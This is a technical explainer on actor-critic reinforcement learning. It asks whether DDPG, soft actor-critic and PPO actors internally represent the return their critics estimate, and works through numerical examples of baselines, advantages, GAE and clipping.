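# Whether actors in actor-critic reinforcement learning represent the return their critics estimate

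## What would it mean for an actor to represent return?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward based on the consequences of its actions, rather than the right answer for each situation. Many widely used versions train two neural networks side by side: an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Developers normally set the critic aside once training ends. It is an open question whether the actor itself has learned to estimate future reward or has only learned dispositions to do what the critic rated well.

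### Reward, return and value

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment, such as the angles of a robot's joints, the position of the pieces on a board, or the text written so far. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, and enters a new state. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each available action. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation, and has to act on that.

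Return is the sum of future rewards from a given moment, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. An action that earns a higher reward now can have a lower return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. Hovering over a crowd earns a high reward now, but the battery is low, and flying to the charger may earn more in the long run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying earns 5 and then nothing, while leaving earns nothing and then 5 on each of the next three steps. With γ at 0.9, staying has a return of 5 and leaving has a return of about 12.2.

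Three quantities build on return. The state value, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

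### The actor and the critic

The simplest way to improve a policy is to raise the probability of actions that preceded a high return. This works, but it is noisy, because a high return may have more to do with a lucky state than with a good action. Bista points out that a reward of 5 may be excellent for a controller running a congested network and terrible for one running an easy network. To correct for this, training subtracts the critic's estimate from the return the agent obtained, and the actor learns from the difference. A quantity used this way is called a baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same arrangement for language models, in which the critic predicts the reward from the prompt and training makes answers that beat the prediction more likely. Bista calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument", and warns that a badly wrong critic can make the actor learn the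 wrong behaviour efficiently.

DDPG, soft actor-critic and PPO use the critic differently. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) for actions that are real numbers, such as the torque on a joint. Its actor outputs one action per state, and training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate of Q. The actor in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) also learns from an estimate of Q, but it outputs a probability distribution over actions and is rewarded for staying random. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, whose critic usually estimates only V. Training combines that estimate with the rewards the agent collected to calculate an advantage for each action taken, and it removes the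 incentive for the actor to change too much in one round of updates.

Once training stops, the critic normally plays no part in what the agent does. DDPG has an actor partly so that the agent doesn't have to search Q for the best action at every step. Lillicrap and colleagues note that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 possible actions. In *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends sequences of study topics, the PPO critic receives a running simulation of the student's mastery that the actor never sees, and the actor alone produces the recommendations after deployment. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and that they often neither save nor release the critic. That paper instead uses the critic to guide a search over possible outputs, so its system does use an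 estimate of return while it runs, but the estimate is outside the actor.

### A rich state and a poor state

Suppose an agent can be in one of two states. Both offer the same two actions, and the episode ends after the agent takes one. The actions have Q values of 10 and 8 in the "rich" state and 3 and 1 in the "poor" state. For now, the policy takes each action half the time.

| State | Q of first action | Q of second action | V | Advantages |
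|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 | 8 | 9 | +1 and −1 |
| Poor | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 and −1 |

The two states have very different values but identical advantages, so an actor that learns from exact advantages gets the same training signal in both. Taking the first action is also best in both. If the policy later settles on that action, V rises to 10 and 3, and the advantages become 0 and −2 in both states. An actor could therefore perform just as well without representing which state has the higher value.

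The level of value does matter one step earlier. Suppose the agent first reaches a fork with a door to each of the two states, no reward for walking through either door, and no discounting. Under the uniform policy, the left door, which leads to the rich state, has a Q of 9 and the right door has a Q of 2, so V at the fork is 5.5 and the advantages are +3.5 and −3.5. The difference in value between the states now reaches the actor as a preference between doors. But the actor can learn that preference as "take the left door" without storing either Q-value.

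### Four things "represent" could mean

Whether such an actor represents return depends on what "represent" means, and researchers use the word in several ways. Machine-learning papers often call any internal activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers this definition too weak to explain what a model does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that carry information, states that carry it in a form the system could use, and states that the system does use. Four claims about an actor and its return need to be kept separate: that value can be decoded from the actor's activations, that an observer can compute a value-like quantity from its action probabilities, that an internal estimate of value causes its choices, and that it behaves in new situations as if it were pursuing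 outcomes to which the critic assigns high value.

To find out whether value is decodable, a researcher records the actor's activations in many states and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the return from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations. But it may be there only because the network processes the screen. If high-return states show a pile of gold, for example, the activations may carry some trace of the gold, and the probe will detect it. A fair test therefore has to measure how much of this information the probe could have got from the screen itself. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) divide the information about value in the actor's features by the information about value in its observations. Even a high ratio doesn't show whether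 the actor uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no causal role. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a format that the probe cannot read.

Computing value from the action probabilities doesn't require looking inside the network. Soft actor-critic suits this approach because Haarnoja and colleagues train the actor towards probabilities proportional to the exponential of Q. With the randomness bonus at its standard weight, an actor that matched this target exactly would take the first action about 88% of the time in both the rich state and the poor one. The logarithm of the odds equals the gap between the two actions' values, which is 2 in both states (10 versus 8 in the rich state, 3 versus 1 in the poor one). An observer can therefore recover the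 gap, but not which state is rich. The evidence for a claim of this kind is a derivation, plus a check of the computed numbers against the critic's estimates or the returns the agent collects. This evidence doesn't show how the actor produces its probabilities, since a lookup table that stored 88% and 12% would pass the same check.

To test the causal claim, experimenters can change or delete the activations that seem to carry value and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Harding requires that removing the information make the system worse at its task, and that the system be able to get the property wrong in a way that explains its mistakes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the second requirement into a procedure in which the experimenter copies information about a property from one input's activations into another's, then checks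 whether the model now mistakes the second input for one that has the property. Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, is a well-known success. Probes could read the board state from its activations, and editing those activations changed the model's outputs, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts.

To test whether an actor represents return, the experimenter has to choose the edit carefully. Suppose an actor estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the larger estimate. In the poor state, adding 7 to both estimates changes them from 3 and 1 to 10 and 8, which should not affect the choice. Raising only the second estimate, from 1 to 5, should change it. An experiment that edits a general sense of how well things are going and finds no effect would therefore be only weak evidence against an internal value estimate.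 A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Baker and colleagues mention the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and controls the frog's strike at prey. Biologists have known of its causal role for decades and still debate what it represents. Similarly, an activation that changes an actor's choices might track danger, or distance to the exit, and match return only because the two were correlated in training.

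How an actor behaves in new situations is a separate question. The informative tests separate things that always occurred together in training. If the better action was always the left-hand button, for example, the experimenter swaps the buttons. In the standard example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun often kept running to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere. The experimenter must also choose whether to compare the actor's behaviour with the critic's estimates or with the actual reward. The critic learned from the same training states as the actor and may be wrong in new ones, so an actor could match one and not the other.

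None of the other three claims guarantees this kind of behaviour. The actor may not use the value that can be decoded from it, and that value may also be specific to the training scenes. Garcin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between an agent's returns on its training levels and on levels in general. The bound increases as the actor's features carry more information about which training level the agent is in. Value can carry this information, since some values occur only in some levels. An actor from which value is easier to decode could therefore generalize worse.

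A quantity computed from action probabilities is no more reliable a guide to whether an actor represents return. An observer can use any policy's action probabilities to construct a scale that ranks its most probable actions highest, even if the policy performs badly. The scale fits the policy's behaviour by construction and need not agree with the critic's estimates.

An actor's internal estimate of return could cause every choice it makes and still lead it to the wrong place. Suppose the estimate depends on the gold pile, because gold and high return always appeared together in training. If the gold is then moved somewhere worthless, the actor will head for it, because the estimate still works as it did in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal other than the rewarded one, and it can happen even when the actor contains a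 value function. An actor can also behave well in new situations without a value function. If coins earn the reward, a habit of picking up coins is enough.

### Two pictures of a trained actor

These distinctions rest on two competing accounts of what the actor has learned. In one, the actor has learned a value function. Somewhere in its layers, it estimates the return from the available actions, and its output depends on how those estimates compare. In the other, the actor has learned a mapping from situations to the actions that the critic rated highly. The critic's estimates shaped this mapping during training, but the actor retains no copy of them.

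An example from Garcin and colleagues shows how little information an actor might need to choose its actions. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so the most compressed actor that still acts perfectly has two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The value depends on how many parts remain to be inspected, so a perfect critic needs a separate internal state for each possible value. Those states would not help the actor, because they do not indicate whether the current part is defective. This is a constructed example about ideal networks. A real actor has room for far more than two internal states, and the argument does not rule out that it also represents value.

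If an actor uses one internal estimate of return for many decisions, editing that estimate should shift its behaviour across many situations in a coordinated way. If the actor is instead a collection of learned associations, there may be no single place to edit, and the effects of any edit should stay local.

Intermediate cases are possible and may well be common. An actor might estimate the difference in return between its actions, which is 2 in both the rich and the poor state, without estimating how high the returns are in either state. It might have one coarse signal that it is close to losing, use it to switch from bold to cautious play, and rely on learned associations for everything else. If the actor and the critic share layers, training the critic can also make features in those layers encode value, and the actor's output may depend on those features heavily, slightly or not at all.

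## What does the critic tell the actor in DDPG and soft actor-critic?

DDPG and soft actor-critic use the reward to train the critic, but not in the actor's update. The actor learns only from the critic, through the slope of its return estimate, Q, which is how much Q would rise or fall if the action changed slightly. In both algorithms, the actor's update leaves out the height of the estimate, which indicates whether the agent is in a good or bad situation.

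### The deterministic policy gradient

To avoid searching for the action with the largest Q at every step, Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proposed moving the policy a little way uphill on Q instead. Write μ(s) for the actor's action in state s and θ for the actor's weights. The weights affect Q(s, μ(s)) only through the action, so the chain rule splits the update into two factors:

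θ ← θ + η · ∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ Q(s,a), with the slope taken at a = μ(s)

Here η is a small step size. The actor's Jacobian, ∇θ μ(s), measures how much each component of the action changes with each weight, and it is computed from the actor alone. The critic supplies ∇ₐ Q, which has one number per component of the action, or seven numbers per state for an arm with seven joints.

Silver and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, averaging the product over the states the policy visits gives the exact gradient of its expected return. The formula needs no extra term for how a change in the policy changes which states it visits. The proof requires the true Q, however, and they warn that with an approximate critic the update may not point in a direction that increases expected return. Even with a perfect critic, the gradient describes Q only near the current action, so an actor can settle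 at a local maximum that is lower than the best one.

Lillicrap and colleagues turned this into DDPG. At each step the agent takes the actor's action plus some random noise, then stores the state, action, reward r and next state s′ in a memory. It draws a batch of stored transitions and calculates a target for each, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q′ and μ′ are slowly updated copies of the critic and actor. The stored reward is used only in this target. The agent adjusts the critic's weights to bring Q(s,a) closer to y, then adjusts the actor's weights using the slope formula, averaged over the batch.

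### Why the level of value drops out

Adding any function c(s) that depends on the state but not on the action to the critic's output leaves the actor's update unchanged. The slope stays the same, since ∇ₐ[Q(s,a) + c(s)] = ∇ₐQ(s,a), and the update's other factor, the Jacobian, doesn't involve Q.

This extends to a whole training run. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, but one adds c(s) to the critic's output whenever it computes the actor's update. The two actors are identical after the first update, so they collect identical data and the critics stay identical too. The same reasoning applies to every later update. Since V(s) depends only on the state, c(s) can be −V(s), which turns Q into the advantage. A DDPG actor trained on advantages would therefore end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on Q.

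One of Silver and colleagues' critics has this freedom. It is the sum of an advantage term, which is linear in the action, and a baseline V(s), which can be any differentiable function of the state. When they trained a simulated octopus arm with 20 action variables, they gave the baseline its own network with 40 hidden units and the actor a network with 8. The baseline helped the critic fit its advantage term but did not directly contribute to the actor's update.

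A quadratic Q makes the point with numbers:

Q(s,a) = c(s) − (k/2)(a − a*)²

The best action is a*, and k sets how steeply Q falls as the action moves away from it. The slope is −k(a − a*). Suppose k = 4, a* = 0.5 and the current action is 0. The current action has a Q of 9.5 if c is 10 and 2.5 if c is 3, but the slope is 2 in both cases. If each update moves the action by a tenth of the slope, the action goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and settles at 0.5, whatever the value of c.

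The steepness k changes the size of the updates but has little effect on where they end. With k = 8 the first slope is 4 and the action reaches 0.5 sooner, but the slope there is zero for every k. The output of a DDPG actor that has reached the best action in each state therefore doesn't indicate how much return a mistake would lose. Steepness does affect the final action when the actor cannot distinguish two states. If their best actions are 0.5 and −0.5, their values of k are 4 and 1, and they are equally common, the actor settles at 0.3, closer to the best action for the state where a mistake loses more return. That action still doesn't depend on c.

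A DDPG actor never receives the value of its current state, but the values of later states still affect it, as they did at the fork between the rich and the poor state. If an action determines the next state s′, then Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γV(s′), so its slope with respect to the action depends partly on how fast V(s′) changes with the action.

### Soft actor-critic and the missing Z(s)

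Write π(a|s) for the action probabilities of the actor in soft actor-critic, and α for the temperature, the weight of its bonus for randomness, or entropy. Q here counts future bonuses as well as future rewards. For each state, Haarnoja and colleagues fit the actor to the target exp(Q(s,a)/α)/Z(s). Z(s) is the integral of exp(Q/α) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. (They write the formula without α, because dividing the rewards by α has the same effect.)

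The fit minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over actions drawn from the actor, of log π minus the log of the target:

E[log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)/α] + log Z(s)

The last term, log Z(s), doesn't depend on the action or the actor's weights. Its derivative with respect to those weights is zero, so the algorithm can leave it out and doesn't need Z(s), which is usually impossible to compute. Adding c(s) to Q lowers the first term by c(s)/α and raises log Z(s) by the same amount, so the objective doesn't change.

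If the actor matched its target exactly, Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) would equal α log Z(s) for every action. This framework defines a state's value as the average of the left-hand side over the actor's actions. The term that drops out is therefore the state's value, rescaled by α, which is why such an actor has the same action probabilities in the rich state as in the poor one.

To compute the gradient, Haarnoja and colleagues write each sampled action as a function of the actor's weights and random noise. The critic again contributes ∇ₐQ, which is multiplied by the sensitivity of the action to the weights. Unlike DDPG, soft actor-critic takes this slope at randomly sampled actions instead of at a single one. The original version also trains a separate network to estimate V(s), but uses it only in the critic's targets.

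### A trace of how much the action matters

Sampling slopes at several actions gives the actor some information that DDPG's actor lacks. For the quadratic Q, the target is proportional to exp(c/α) · exp(−k(a − a*)²/2α). The first factor is constant, and Z(s) cancels it. The second has the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean a* and variance α/k, so a Gaussian actor can match the target exactly. With α = 0.2 and k = 4, the variance is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22.

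| c | k | DDPG action | Soft actor-critic mean | Soft actor-critic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With k = 4, the critic's slope is +0.8 at an action of 0.3 and −0.8 at 0.7, so it pulls the sampled actions together while the entropy bonus pushes them apart. When the slopes are steeper, the two effects balance at a narrower distribution.

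The actor's variance is α/k, so k can't be inferred from it without knowing the temperature α. Doubling every reward at a fixed temperature doubles k and halves the variance. Haarnoja and colleagues found that training was sensitive to reward scale. Very small rewards left the policy almost uniform, and very large ones made it almost deterministic. They multiplied rewards by 5 in four of their simulated tasks and by 20 in a humanoid task with 17 action variables.

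More importantly, k measures how much the choice of action matters, not how good the situation is. The actor produces a wide distribution both in a hopeless state, where no action helps, and in a safe state, where nothing can go wrong. The trained agent may not use the variance either. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated theirs using the mean action, which generally gave higher returns than sampling. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that the ordinary return objective reappears as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit the variance also goes to zero, so it no longer reflects k.

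Limits on actions complicate the reading further. A Gaussian sample could exceed a motor's maximum torque, so implementations usually draw a Gaussian sample u and take the action tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes this as the most common action distribution in continuous control. The network then outputs the variance of u rather than of the action. Near an action of 0.5, a small change in u changes the action by 0.75 times as much, so an action variance of 0.05 corresponds to a variance of roughly 0.09 in u. This conversion depends on the mean and becomes inaccurate close to the limits, so the same k can give different variances of u in different states.

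Squashing also shifts the most probable action away from tanh of the Gaussian's mean, which agents normally use as their action in evaluation. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had the agent take the most probable action instead, and rewards rose in all four tasks that used a simulated humanoid with 61 action variables. So the mean output of a squashed actor doesn't reliably indicate the best action, just as its variance doesn't reliably indicate k.

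### Errors the actor inherits

The reward reaches these actors only through the critic, so they learn about it as the critic estimates it. They use the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, which is less reliable than the estimate itself because the critic's training penalizes errors in value rather than slope. The estimated values can be close to correct while their slopes are badly wrong.

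D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, compared a critic's slopes with the true ones on a pendulum task, where they could calculate the true slopes from the simulator. They froze a randomly initialized actor and trained only its critic. With standard training, the critic failed completely to predict the true slope. A critic trained to match slopes as well as values learned to predict it. They also report, with some surprise, that standard training produces reasonably good policies even when the slopes are far from correct. The test covers one simple task and a random policy, so it doesn't show that critics are this bad in general, but it gives reason to doubt that a critic with accurate values must also give the actor accurate slopes.

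Na and Lee (2026) use an even simpler case in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*. There is one state, the action lies between −1 and 1, and the agent earns 1 if the action is very close to 0.5 and 0 otherwise. DDPG's critic learned an irregular curve with erratic slopes. A perfect critic would hardly have helped more, because the true Q has a slope of zero almost everywhere. An actor can learn this task from slopes only if the critic misestimates Q by smoothing the step into a hill.

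Conversely, a critic can be wrong about values and still be useful. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their trained critics' estimates with the returns the agents later collected. The estimates were accurate for pendulum and cartpole but worse for harder tasks, yet the actors still became competent at those tasks. One possible explanation is that much of the error was a c(s) term, which is the same for every action in a state and so has no effect on the actor there.

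Some of the critic's errors are systematic. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that deterministic policy gradients lead to overestimation. They compare two actors after small updates from the same starting point, the first following the slope of the critic's estimate and the second following the slope of the true Q. The first actor does at least as well as the second by the critic's estimate, while the second does at least as well as the first by the true Q. If the critic, on average, doesn't underrate the second actor, then its estimate for the first must be at least as high as the first actor's true value. Less formally, the actor moves towards actions to which the critic gives high values, and some of those values are high only by mistake.

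The error then feeds back into the critic's training, because the critic's target contains Q′(s′, μ′(s′)), the estimate for an action that the actor chose partly because the critic overestimated its value. Fujimoto and colleagues compared DDPG's estimates with average returns over 1,000 episodes on two simulated walking tasks and found clear overestimation in both.

Because of the invariance to c(s), overestimating every action in a state by the same amount does no harm within that state, but it can mislead the actor in earlier states. Consider again the fork whose doors lead to a rich state worth 9 and a poor state worth 2. If the critic overrates both actions in the poor state by 8, its estimate of that state's value rises to 10. The actor still gets the right signal in the poor state, but as the error passes back through the targets, the actor at the fork gets a signal to take the door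 to the poor state.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) as a remedy. It trains two critics toward a target that uses the lower of their two estimates. It also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, and adds a little noise to the target's action so that neighbouring actions get similar values. The actor still follows the slope of a single critic. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, TD3 reached an average return of about 4,372, against 889 for a carefully tuned DDPG. In a separate comparison, removing the second critic cut TD3's return on Ant from 4,185 to 850, but slightly raised it on another task, HalfCheetah. Soft actor-critic also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, both to update the actor and to train its value network.

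*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) points out that taking the lower estimate in TD3 can cause underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that risk because an actor tends to choose actions less often when the critic underestimates them, so those errors spread less. Whether or not the lower estimate is used, the actor has no access to the true return. If an actor trained this way does represent an estimate of return, it is more natural to compare that estimate with the critic's than with the rewards the agent actually collects.

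### Value without a training signal

The invariance to c(s) removes one reason to expect the actor to encode V(s), but V(s) can still be decodable from the actor's output. Suppose an agent on a line has to reach position 0, its best action at position x is −x/2, and the value of that position is −x². If the actor has learned the best action and outputs a, the value is −4a². The output gives the value even though no update contained V(s), because the action and the value both depend on x.

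Suppose instead that half of the episodes have a red background, last a fixed time, and end with a bonus of 5 whatever the agent does. The bonus raises V throughout those episodes but doesn't change the slope of Q with respect to the action, so the critic's gradient doesn't train the actor to track the colour. The actor may still carry information about colour, because its random initial weights pass some of it to later layers and training creates pressure to remove it only where it disturbs the action.

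The updates also constrain only the actor's outputs, so they are compatible with both an actor that estimates returns internally and one that maps situations straight to actions. In agents that take images as input, information about V(s) can enter the actor directly if the critic's loss trains the image-processing layers that the actor uses.

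## What information about return reaches the actor in PPO?

PPO's actor learns from the rewards the agent collected as well as from the critic. Training assigns an estimated advantage, a single number, to each action the agent took, and makes the action more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. DDPG instead trains its actor using the slope of the critic's estimate.

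### The policy gradient

Suppose first that the agent makes a single choice and that action a earns reward R(a). The expected reward is J(θ) = Σₐ π(a)R(a), where θ again stands for the actor's weights. Its gradient is Σₐ ∇π(a)R(a), which the agent can't compute because it doesn't know the rewards of actions it hasn't taken. But ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), so

∇J = Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) R(a) = E[∇log π(a) · R(a)]

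This is an average over the actions the agent takes, so sampled actions give an estimate of it. The vector ∇log π(a) is the direction of weight change that most increases the log-probability of a, and the reward sets how far the weights move in that direction.

In a longer episode, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Rewards from before step t also cancel on average, since the action at step t can't affect them. The result is the policy gradient theorem:

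∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Q(sₜ,aₜ)]

The return the agent collected after step t can replace Q, because Q is the average of such returns. The formula is exact when there is no discounting. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats a γ below 1 as a way to reduce noise that introduces some bias. Since the formula contains no ∇ₐQ, it works for discrete actions, and in principle it can be used without a critic.

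### Why a baseline cancels on average

Subtracting any function b(s) from Q leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In a given state, the baseline contributes

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The baseline may also depend on earlier states and actions, but not on the action it helps to score. For example, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, predict a baseline from a language model's own activations. They take those activations from a separate answer to the same prompt to keep the gradient unbiased. If b(s) is V(s), the advantage replaces Q.

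The rich state (Q values of 10 and 8) and the poor state (3 and 1) show what cancels and what doesn't. Suppose one weight per state sets the log-odds of taking the first action, and both actions currently have a probability of one half. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, which gives these updates, before multiplying by the step size:

| State | Baseline | Update after first action | Update after second action | Average |
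|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| Rich | 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Poor | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Poor | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The average is the same in all four rows. Without a baseline, the level of return affects the actor only as noise, which is larger in the rich state. In this simple case, the correct baseline removes the noise completely.

This invariance is weaker than the one in DDPG, where adding c(s) to the critic's output doesn't change the actor's updates. In PPO, changing the baseline changes individual updates but not their average. Two PPO runs with different baselines therefore diverge after the first batch, even if they use the same random numbers.

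### Sampled rewards, with the critic as a yardstick

It would be a simplification to say that PPO's actor learns only what its critic has learned. PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed. It starts from the critic's error at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is positive if the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state exceeds its estimate for the current one. The estimated advantage adds up these errors from step t onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

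Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the critic estimates values of 4, 5 and 3 for three successive states, the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the errors are +1, −2 and +7. The first action's advantage is 1 if λ is 0, about 5.4 if λ is 0.95, and 6 if λ is 1.

That last number is the collected return of 10 minus the critic's estimate of 4. At λ = 1, the critic's estimates for later states always cancel, leaving

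Âₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … − V(sₜ)

At λ = 1, the advantage uses sampled rewards, and the critic supplies only a baseline. Errors in the critic make the updates noisier but leave the expected update correct. At λ = 0, the advantage includes only one sampled reward, the immediate one, and the critic's estimate replaces all later rewards.

Intermediate values of λ mix the two. A reward l steps ahead has a weight of γˡ in the return. GAE gives a fraction λˡ of that weight to the reward the actor received and the rest to the critic's forecasts of it. In the experiments that introduced PPO, Schulman and colleagues used a λ of 0.95, which makes the fraction about half at 13 or 14 steps and about 8% at 50 steps. They also cut experience into segments, of 128 steps in their Atari games, and used the critic's estimate for whatever came after the segment. When a segment ends before the episode does,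 later rewards therefore reach the actor only through the critic, even with λ at 1.

Using sampled rewards reduces the effect of the critic's errors on the actor. If the critic in the fork example values the poor state at 10 instead of 2, it misleads the actor at λ = 0, as in DDPG. At λ = 0.95, the estimate for the door to the poor state, before subtracting the baseline, averages 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4, which is still well below the 9 for the door to the rich state. An internal estimate of return in a PPO actor therefore need not reproduce all of its critic's errors.

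Schulman, Moritz and colleagues found that intermediate values of λ worked best for balancing a pole on a cart and for two-legged walking. On the pole task, λ between 0.92 and 0.98 gave the fastest improvement. They report that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. But when a simulated biped had to stand up from lying on its back, λ = 1 did about as well as λ = 0.96.

If the critic fits its latest data so closely that every δₜ becomes zero, the actor's update also becomes zero. The actor learns from the difference between the critic's estimates and what happened, so training computes the advantages before updating the critic on the new data.

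### The clipped objective

After collecting a batch, PPO makes several passes over it. As the actor changes, the data come increasingly from an outdated policy, so PPO keeps track of the ratio ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_old(aₜ|sₜ), where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. The actor maximizes

E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At the start of the first pass, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the average of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)Âₜ. With ε = 0.2, if an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.4 doesn't either. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero when the probability has moved the wrong way, so training can correct it.

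Clipping adds no information about return and obscures some of the information in the advantages. An action with an advantage of 10 changes the weights more than one with an advantage of 1, but the limits on the ratio are the same for both. Across seven simulated robot tasks, "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports an average score of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on large changes. A random policy scores 0 on this scale, and the best result scores 1.

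### Normalizing advantages

Many implementations also normalize the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, if the advantages in a batch are 2, −2, 1 and −1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 1.58, so the normalized advantages are about 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63.

If every reward is ten times larger and the critic's estimates grow to match, the advantages become 20, −20, 10 and −10. Their standard deviation also grows tenfold, to 15.8, so the normalized advantages are unchanged and the actor gets the same signal. In practice, the critic may take longer to learn the larger values. Soft actor-critic, by contrast, is sensitive to reward scale.

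A batch with advantages of 5, 1, 4 and 2 produces the same four numbers, since each advantage is 3 higher than in the original batch. All four actions turned out better than the critic predicted, yet the actor becomes less likely to take two of them.

Normalization preserves the relative sizes of advantages within a batch. If one state has advantages of 2 and −2 and another has 1 and −1, the first pair still has twice the weight of the second. The actor therefore receives information about in which states its choice of action matters more, but in units that change from batch to batch. Late in training, when most advantages are small, normalization enlarges them.

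### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't matter if all episodes last equally long or never end. In an endless episode, an extra reward of c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q and every V, so the advantages don't change. If episodes end after different numbers of steps, subtracting the batch mean may not remove the constant's effect.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best when actions can end the episode early, because an agent that survives longer receives the constant more often. Suppose a walking robot gets a reward of −0.1 at every step for the energy it uses, and can either fall over, which ends the episode after one step, or walk for 20 steps. Without discounting, falling has a return of −0.1 and walking has a return of −2, so falling is better. Adding 0.2 to every reward changes the returns to +0.1 and +2, so walking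 is better. Normalization can't undo this, because the constant has changed the two returns by different amounts.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues relied on this effect. They rewarded their robots for forward speed, penalized effort and impacts, and added a constant reward of 0.2 per step for the biped and 0.05 for the four-legged robot. An episode ended if the robot's centre of mass fell below a set height. They note that without the constant reward, the penalties might have led to a policy that ended episodes as quickly as possible.

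Another change to the rewards can alter values greatly without affecting the advantages. Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. From state s onward, the discounted added terms cancel except for −Φ(s), provided Φ is zero in the state where the episode ends. Q and V in state s therefore both fall by Φ(s), and the advantages stay the same. If Φ is the original V, every state in the reshaped task has a value of zero under the same policy. With exact advantages, the actor would still get the same training signal as in the original task, even if state values there differ widely.

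### What a single update contains

These results concern exact advantages or expected gradients, but the actor learns from individual samples. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent gets one attempt, and the critic is correct. V(s) is then the probability of success. With λ = 1 and no normalization, a success has an advantage of 1 − V(s) and a failure has an advantage of −V(s). In a state where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure. In a state where it succeeds 10% of the time, the advantages are 0.9 and −0.1.

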